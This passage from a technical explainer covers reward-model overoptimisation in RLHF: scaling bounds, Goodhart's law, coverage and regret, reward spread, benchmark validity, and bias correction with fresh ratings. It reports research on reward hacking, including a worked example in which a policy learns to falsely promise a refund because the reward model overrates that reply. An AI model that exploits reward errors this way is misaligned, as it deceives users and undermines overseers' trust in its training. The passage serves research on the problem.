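The second bound uses only the number of comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Let $Z$ be the highest value of $R-\mu$ among the relevant replies that appear in the comparisons, or zero if none is above average. The gain is at most the average of $Z$. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

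$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$, as before, gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The second bound would hold even if every rating were perfect. It grows slowly because the best of many normal draws improves only a little as the number of draws increases. Noise affects how close a method can get to the bound. Aouad and colleagues construct a method that picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies, compares every pair, and ranks each reply by its share of wins. With many ratings and a large budget, its gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, with or without noise. That is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound, because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$.

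This slow growth is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result that the shortfall from reward model errors can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of ratings. Their result is for a fixed KL penalty, so the best possible policy stays the same while the fitted policy approaches it. Here, the developer uses additional ratings to search for ever rarer and better replies.

### The experiment

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 replies to each. They split each prompt's replies into 300 pairs, and the gold model compared the two replies in each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They fitted proxies to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

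They then sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, they found the $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ sampling gave the highest average gold score. They also reweighted the same replies by the exponential of the proxy's score, which approximates the exact solution for training with a KL penalty. They then fitted a curve $a+b\,f(M)$ to the peak gains of ten proxies. The table gives the share of the variation that each choice of $f$ explains in four of the ten settings.

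| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and 95% to 96% with noisy labels, a third of which were wrong. It fitted well even though the gold scores were not normally distributed for the four prompts the team checked.

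This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, since the curves for $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fit much worse. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ are nearly linear functions of each other over this range, and the data for the smallest proxy can't distinguish them. The fitted constant $a$ also lets the curve start anywhere, while the theory fixes its starting point.

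Each prompt in the experiment had 300 comparisons, so a larger $M$ also meant more prompts, and the results may not apply to extra ratings for the same prompts. Each proxy was trained on one pass through its data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy with 600 comparisons received one update and the one with 300,000 received 500. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, although Gao and colleagues found that extra passes made no difference. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies or collect human ratings for the test, and they name both as future work.

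### What a hundred times more ratings buys

Suppose that all the ratings are relevant to every prompt, so $p=1$, and that the KL budget is large enough not to matter. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 3{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{12.6}{8.0}}\approx1.25.$$

Increasing the number of ratings from 3,000 to 300,000 therefore raises the gain by about 25%, and another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add about 17%. If only 1% of the ratings are relevant to a typical prompt, the first increase raises the gain by about 53%, because the developer starts with the equivalent of 30 comparisons.

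The overlap in the experiment was probably far from complete. The largest $n$, 8,192, corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0. With full overlap, the upper bound would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, where $\log(1+2M)$ passes 8.0. But the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. Either the ratings for one prompt helped only a little with other prompts, or the proxies fell well short of the bound.

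Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. With full overlap, it would grow only from 8.0 to 12.6 as the comparisons grow from 3,000 to 300,000. If the reference policy gives a kind of reply with probability $q$, a policy that always gives that kind has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/q)$. With a budget of 12.6, a policy can therefore specialise completely only in kinds of reply that the reference policy gives at least once in 300,000 attempts. The 300,000 comparisons contain 600,000 replies, so raters have probably seen even the rarest of these kinds once or twice.

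The budget limits only an average, so it is not a guarantee. A policy could stay within 12.6 and still, about two-thirds of the time, give a kind of reply that is a thousand times rarer. A developer who uses PPO also can't take the number from best-of-$n$ experiments, because PPO uses much more KL divergence for the same gain.

### Why the true reward falls

In Aouad and colleagues' model, training past the budget is useless but harmless if the proxy is as good as the ratings allow. Such a proxy scores each reply at its expected true reward given the ratings. Its scores are therefore right on average for any policy, so a policy that raises the score also raises the expected true reward. The model explains only what *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimisation is useless, and not the strong form, in which it is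 harmful.

A rare reply that the proxy overrates can produce the strong form. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three replies, whose true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common replies correctly but scores the worst reply slightly above the best. The exact solution for training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives the following averages.

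| | Reference policy | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.03$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.003$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.552 | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.639 |
| True reward | 0.743 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.784 | 0.415 |
| Share of the third reply | 2% | 4% | 7% | 23% | 97% |

At first the policy mostly replaces the second reply with the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second reply has almost disappeared, the policy can raise the score further only by giving the third reply more often.

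An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows in best-of-$n$ sampling. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose people like a reply only if its proxy score is in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, or if it is in the top 0.001%. They will like the chosen reply 10% of the time with $n=1$, 93% with $n=30$, 10% with $n=10{,}000$ and almost always with $n=1{,}000{,}000$. The theorem holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

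Normally distributed errors that are independent of true reward reduce the gain from training without reversing it. This can also hold when error and true reward are correlated. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if error and true reward are jointly normal and true reward varies more than error, selecting for ever higher scores raises true reward without limit.

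Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous because a policy can exploit them while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the chance that the reference policy's reply is overrated by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$. A policy can raise its average score by at least one point by giving a reply overrated by more than 1,000 points once in 1,000 attempts, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.013. If it instead gives a reply overrated by more than a million points once in a million attempts, the divergence is about 0.00003. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by one point would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

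Kwa and colleagues call this effect of heavy tails catastrophic Goodhart and prove it both for selection by score and for training with a KL penalty. If errors are independent of true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true reward of replies scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly all the highest scores come from huge errors, which are unrelated to true reward. Such errors can therefore wipe out the gain from optimisation, but in this result they don't push true reward below its starting level.

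Average true reward can fall to its lowest possible value only if large errors favour bad replies. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which worse replies tend to have larger errors, and the average true reward falls to that minimum as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so a heavy tail is not the only thing that matters. Doubling the threshold cuts the true reward to a quarter in one version, and to a sixteenth in another with a lighter tail.

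Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality can make the true reward fall. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right about replies whose true reward is above 1 or below −1. For the rest it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The average true reward is about 0.74 among replies that score at least 1, but only about 0.34 among those that score at least 3, because most of those are ordinary replies with large errors. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to zero as the threshold rises. It actually turns around near a threshold of 4 and climbs slowly towards 1.)

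Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested, so they suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from a relationship between error and quality. That explanation is the more likely one for language models, which tend to write overly long replies after training, among other habits that suggest reward models make systematic errors on replies unlike the rated ones. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold if policies become able to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

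### When full optimisation is worse than none

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a harsher case, in which a highly capable system acts in the world and its reward depends only on the outcome. They compare a system that acts at random with one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, but a very capable robot that maximises a meaningless score may rearrange the world to do so, and most ways of rearranging the world are bad for people. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between the results of these two systems.

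They then ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for full optimisation to stay above the threshold. Let $v$ be the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. Then

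$$\text{bits needed}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right).$$

With $v=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ appears because the developer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify good outcomes for many different circumstances.

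The theorem assumes that the system knows its environment and optimises perfectly, and that the developer fixes the proxy beforehand. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models generalise, which can change the answer completely. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where $p_{\text{att}}$ refers to reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that $p_{\text{att}}$ could still be tiny, for instance if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But a chatbot can produce some answer from a group such as "a correct and polite answer" for most prompts. With $p_{\text{att}}$ close to 1, the bound in the example is about 2.3 bits, which is no obstacle.

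The theorem is therefore a serious reason for concern about capable systems in unfamiliar circumstances, but it has little bearing on ordinary chatbot training. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, however few bits of information the developer provides, there is some proxy that, optimised by the right amount, does better than acting without information.

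### What more ratings can cure

More ratings mostly reduce chance errors on common kinds of reply. Errors on rare replies shrink only once raters have seen such replies. The third reply in the example above makes up 2% of the reference policy's output, so 3,000 comparisons would include it about 120 times, enough for a flexible reward model to learn that people dislike it. A kind of reply that the reference policy gives once in ten million attempts would probably be missing even from 300,000 comparisons. But once training has made such a reply common, a small sample from the trained policy would contain many examples. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeating the cycle of rating, fitting and training reduced overoptimisation, though the improvement slowed after about three rounds.

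If the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, more ratings make it settle on the wrong scores more consistently. A larger model trained on the same data can help, as Gao and colleagues found with 90,000 comparisons. Neither more ratings nor a larger model corrects errors in the ratings themselves, such as the extra hearts that taught Meta's chatbot to say "bye".

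## Why test accuracy does not settle how good the policy will be

Before training a policy, a developer usually chooses among several fitted reward models by test accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. Random guessing gets half the pairs right. Even an ideal model would fall short of 100% on human labels, because people disagree.

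Test accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, and only for the pairs in the test set. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and on the scores of replies that may look nothing like those in the test set. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models could be almost equally accurate and still so often give the top score to different replies.

### A rare reply that becomes the favourite

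Suppose the reference policy gives the traveller the refund reply 50% of the time and the apology 49.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% of the time, it falsely promises that the airline has already paid the refund. True satisfaction with the three replies is 3.6, 3.4 and 1.5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the false promise 4.5. If each test pair is two independent draws from the reference policy, only 0.2% of pairs contain a false promise, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly.

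The exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives these results:

| | Reference policy | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false promises | 0.1% | 0.3% | 12% | 93% |
| True satisfaction | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Mean squared error of the reward model | 0.009 | 0.024 | 1.0 | 8.4 |

The reward model is the same in every column. Its error grows because the policy produces more of the replies that the reward model misjudges. This change in the replies is called distribution shift.

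Coverage is how well the rated data represent the replies a policy gives. One measure is the largest ratio of a reply's probability under the policy to its share of the data. At $\beta=0.1$ this ratio is about 930, for the false promise. The mean squared error under the policy can't exceed this ratio times the mean squared error on the data, and here it equals that limit.

### When low error guarantees a good policy

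The regret of a policy is the true reward of the best possible policy minus the true reward of the policy itself. Without a penalty, the trained policy in the example always gives the false promise, so its regret is $3.6-1.5=2.1$.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) put the general problem in the subtitle of a paper on learned rewards: low training error does not guarantee low regret. A short calculation shows what a guarantee would take. Let $y^*$ be the best reply, $\hat y$ the one with the highest score, and $e$ the model's error. Since $\hat y$ scores at least as high as $y^*$, the regret is at most the amount by which the model underrates $y^*$ plus the amount by which it overrates $\hat y$. If the mean absolute error on the data is $\delta$ and every reply makes up at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the data, then

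$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(\hat y)\ \le\ |e(y^*)|+|e(\hat y)|\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{p_{\min}}.$$

In the example $\delta$ is 0.003 and $p_{\min}$ is 0.001, so the bound is 3. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the developer would need a mean error below 0.0001. That might be possible with three replies. A language model can produce replies with probabilities far below one in a trillion, so no achievable error gives a useful guarantee. And whatever $\delta$ the developer reaches, there could still be a reply that makes up $\delta/3$ of the data and that the model overrates by three points. (The $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ bound for long tasks doesn't help, because its $\delta$ is an average over the trained policy's own behaviour.)

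### Being cautious about what the data don't cover

A falsely high score could come from systematic error, but chance alone can do the same damage. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward model has exactly the right form. They prove that there is still a problem with four options in which the policy that takes the fitted model's top-scoring option has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects.

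For example, suppose one comparison is between reply A and a reply C that is one point worse, and all the others are between A and a reply B. People would choose C over A 27% of the time. When they do, the plain fit has no other data on C, so it scores C as far above A as the model allows. The policy then always gives C, so the expected regret is at least 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

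Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic fit. It keeps every set of feature weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons, values each policy by the least favourable of these sets, and picks the policy with the highest such value. With probability at least $1-\eta$, its regret is at most

$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\eta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons, and $C$ a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. The factor $\kappa$ is large when the comparisons cover the best policy's replies poorly. Only the best policy's replies need good coverage. A bad reply that people have rarely compared has a very low worst-case value, so the policy avoids it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in general.

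If the best reply is rare in the data, $\kappa$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The method is also hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can easily list all the weights that fit the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a practical substitute. Ensemble penalties are another attempt at caution, but they miss errors that all the models share.

### Reweighting old ratings towards the new policy

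Unlimited ratings would eventually remove chance errors in the scores of replies that keep appearing in the data, but they would not fix the errors of a model that is too simple. A straight line fitted to the left half of a curve can be far off on the right half, however many points it is fitted to. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) similarly argues that the reward model that best fits the reference policy's replies is generally not the one that best fits the trained policy's replies.

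They therefore refit the reward model during training on the same comparisons, but multiply each comparison's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The weights make comparisons between replies that the current policy favours count for more. The weighted average loss on the old data then equals the average loss on pairs from the current policy, so the refitted reward model approaches the best fit for that policy as the data grow. This requires an upper limit on the weights, and the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight.

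The weights can become very large. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, a comparison between the false promise and the refund reply would count about 60,000 times as much as one between the refund reply and the apology. About six of 3,000 comparisons would involve a false promise, and those six would almost entirely determine the fit. Reweighting reduces the reward model's bias on replies the policy now produces, but it increases the model's variance.

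To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to a power, which is 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This reduces the factor of 60,000 to 1.01, and even a factor of $10^{40}$, which is possible for long replies, to 1.10. So the reward model they train is close to an unweighted one.

The method still did well. Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and refitted the reward model every 100,000 rollouts. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's replies to reference replies.

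| Task and policy | Standard training | Three rounds with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Most of the gain probably has another cause. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further. In a separate test with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing the reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. These are single runs. In the first row of the table above, which averages three runs, the standard deviation between runs was 2.7 points for standard training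 and 1.7 for the new method, so the last few points could be chance. (Weakening the KL penalty throughout also helped standard training, but not as much as the full method.)

The standard deviation of 2.7 points includes reward-model variance, because each of the three runs had its own reference policy and its own set of comparisons. The spread between Banerjee and colleagues' 80 runs does not, because they all used the same reward scores. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

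### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every reply correctly and still be slow to train on. Suppose one model scores the refund reply 3.6 and the apology 3.4, while another scores them 3.51 and 3.49. Both have perfect accuracy. If the policy gives each reply half the time, the first model produces a gradient of 0.05 and the second produces one of 0.005. With the same step size and no KL penalty, training on the second model takes ten times as long to produce the same change in the policy.

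The general reason follows from the REINFORCE formula. If the baseline is the average score, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|^2}.$$

The variance under the first root is the reward spread, which is how much one reward model's scores vary across the policy's replies to one prompt. When the spread is small, the gradient is small too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient also can't grow quickly in this case. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the spread to the power $-1/3$, so a spread a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

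They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model needs only to give one good reply a much higher score than everything else. It can misrank all the other replies, because the policy moves quickly to the good one. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. If a model separates only replies that a policy almost never gives, its spread for that policy is close to zero. (The last two theorems assume exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for each reply.)

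Reward spread and reward-model variance are different but related. If a reward model's errors are independent of true quality, its reward spread is the variance of true quality plus the variance of the errors. A noisier fit therefore has more spread, and the policy's score rises faster, partly because training favors responses that the reward model overrates.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each reply is the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. They used a public reward model as the gold model. They then trained five reward models that differed in how many training pairs came from the policy itself, and made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

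| Reward model | Spread | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the fitted models worked better than training on the gold model. With longer training, the fitted models lost this advantage, as the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

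Across the six reward models, the correlation between spread and the gain in true reward after one pass was 0.83. For accuracy, it was −0.28 on the policy's replies and −0.51 on the public dataset. The average of spread and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six models, the 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five fitted models, spread and accuracy on the policy's replies rise together, so only the artificial sixth model separates them. The experiment is good evidence that low spread slows training, but weak evidence that spread predicts results among reward models developers would use.

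A second experiment, with four public reward models, showed that choosing a reward model by spread alone is risky. One model had the highest spread for every starting policy, and the policies' scores rose the most under it. But the model was inaccurate, so the scores rose without a matching rise in the true reward.

GRPO rescales each group's scores, so it would undo a simple compression like the one in the sixth model. The rescaling also enlarges errors when a reward model can barely distinguish between the replies.

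### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Accuracy also treats all misranked pairs alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter by following a reply's logit during training. (The logit is the number that the policy exponentiates to get a probability.) In the simplest case, where replies share no features, the logit of reply $y$ changes at the rate

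$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. A reply thus gains from training only if it scores above average, and it gains slowly if it is rare. From this, Shang and colleagues derive five types of error.

| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | The reply isn't the best one | Usually harmless |
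| Wrong score for a very rare reply | Training is short enough | Harmless |
| Low score for a mediocre reply | The reply starts out more probable than the best one | Can speed up training |
| Middling score for a bad reply | The reply starts out more probable than the best one | Can stall training |
| Top score for a bad reply | The score is higher than the best reply's | Can make the policy worse |

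To see how an error can help, suppose the best reply earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, as in Shang and colleagues' simulations. Suppose also that the policy starts by giving the best reply 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20%, and a very large number of bad replies the other 79%. The average reward is then −0.62. The best reply's logit rises at a rate of $0.01\times1.62=0.016$ and the mediocre reply's at $0.20\times1.42=0.284$, almost 18 times as fast. The mediocre reply gains so much that the probability of the best reply falls at first.

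As the policy settles on the mediocre reply, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best reply's advantage shrinks to 0.2 while its probability is tiny, so progress toward the best reply almost stops. If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1, only the best reply scores above average, and the policy moves straight to it.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best reply is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that replies share no features, that one reply is best and one is mediocre, and that all the others are worse than the initial average. If the best and mediocre replies have opposing features, the delay is even longer and may never end. If the two are similar, learning to give the mediocre reply can help the policy find the best one.

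The theorem also assumes exact gradients, so even a very rare reply contributes to every update. In practice, a policy that never samples the best reply can't learn to give it, and penalising the mediocre reply would then leave the policy with nothing good to learn.

Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare replies barely change the policy, but the threshold for "sufficiently rare" falls exponentially with training time. This is consistent with the example of the false promise, which made up 0.1% of the data but came to dominate the policy because training lasted long enough. If the errors are at most one point and the features have length 1, keeping the change below 1% for one unit of time requires the affected replies to start at a frequency below about one in a million.

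That threshold is very cautious. With their equation and no KL penalty, the policy in the false-promise example gives the refund reply 90% of the time after about 33 units. The false promise takes over only after about 10,000 units, so a developer who stops early would not see the problem.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such delay. With $n=1{,}000$, at least one reply is a false promise 63% of the time, and the reward model picks one whenever one appears. With $n=16$, that happens only 1.6% of the time.

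### Two tests of the classification

Shang and colleagues used their classification to adjust test accuracy. They don't count a misranked pair as an error if the reply people liked less scores below the policy's average, since the policy is unlikely to move towards it. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured the gain in true reward with a gold model.

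The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a rank correlation with the gain above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the improvement is suggestive at best. Giving less weight to pairs of improbable replies did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on rare replies were not the main reason for the weak correlations. Accuracy on a public benchmark predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set.

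The second test used rewards that a program can check. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once (one example is starting the reply with a verb). One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction far more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy at first, both rewards tended to work. But in some cases where one instruction was much easier, the model quickly learned both with half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

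A reward model for satisfaction could cause the same kind of stall. If polite, vague replies are common and score fairly well, a policy may settle on them long before it finds one that solves the problem.

### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Several recent studies have tested whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy, and their findings differ widely.

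In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models with PPO. Low benchmark scores went with poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The study reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation. Most of its tasks also have right answers, so it is only indirect evidence about human satisfaction.

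*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO. Accuracy on the study's own benchmark, CARE, accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark. So benchmark accuracy can predict results after reinforcement learning, at least if the benchmark's content is close to what the developer cares about.

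Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to very different policies. They studied reward models that write a justification before choosing between two replies. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose.

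The difference lay in the justifications. RRM-32B often made the right choice for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this was true of 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a fidelity score, which counts a choice as correct only if the justification also matches a reference written by a stronger AI model.

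The table gives the correlations with the policies' average results for the seven reward models that Lai and colleagues compared. The last two columns leave out RRM-32B and are calculated from the figures they published for the other six.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
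| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Accuracy thus did poorly largely because of one reward model, RRM-32B. That case matters because developers want to foresee a collapse, and the fidelity score did distinguish RRM-32B from the other models. But it is one collapse, and accuracy was a reasonable guide among the other six.

These studies probably disagree partly because they use reward models in different ways. In best-of-16 sampling the replies come from a fixed policy, so there is little distribution shift, the gaps between scores don't matter, and rare errors seldom appear. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$. In reinforcement learning, distribution shift, score gaps and rare errors all matter. The range of reward models also matters, because a correlation over 113 models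 that include very poor ones will tend to be higher than one over a few good ones.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) pairs replies that meet a particular user's needs with replies that neglect them. Without seeing the user's history, the best reward model chose correctly 75.9% of the time in its best category. Some of that success may come from general quality, since human judges also rated the neglectful replies 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts the results of best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences.

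Even a well-chosen benchmark ranks reward models without considering which policy they will train. Malik and colleagues found that training results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even when the reward model had a top score. Low spread or poor coverage could explain the drop, but Malik and colleagues did not test either explanation. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

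## Correcting a reward model with fresh human ratings

A developer can check a trained policy by asking people to rate a few hundred of its replies. That is usually too few ratings to fit a new reward model, but it can be enough to estimate how far off the old one is on average. Adding this estimated error to the old reward model's mean score removes the bias but introduces noise from the new ratings.

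### The corrected average

Suppose the policy generates $N$ rollouts $\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_N$ and the reward model scores them all. People rate a separate random sample of $n$ replies from the same policy, giving reply $y_i$ the rating $s_i$. The corrected estimate of the mean rating is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i-\hat r(y_i)\big).$$

On average, the first term equals the model's mean score, and the second equals the mean rating minus the model's mean score. Adding them cancels the model's mean score, so $\hat\mu$ is an unbiased estimate of the mean rating no matter how wrong the model is.

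The correction works only if the rated sample is random and the developer did not use it to fit the model. A model flexible enough to fit its training ratings exactly would have residuals (the gaps $s_i-\hat r(y_i)$) of zero on them, so the correction would be zero even if the model were badly wrong about everything else. A developer with few ratings can split them into five parts, fit the model on four, compute residuals on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

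The two samples are independent, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\hat r)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}{N}.$$

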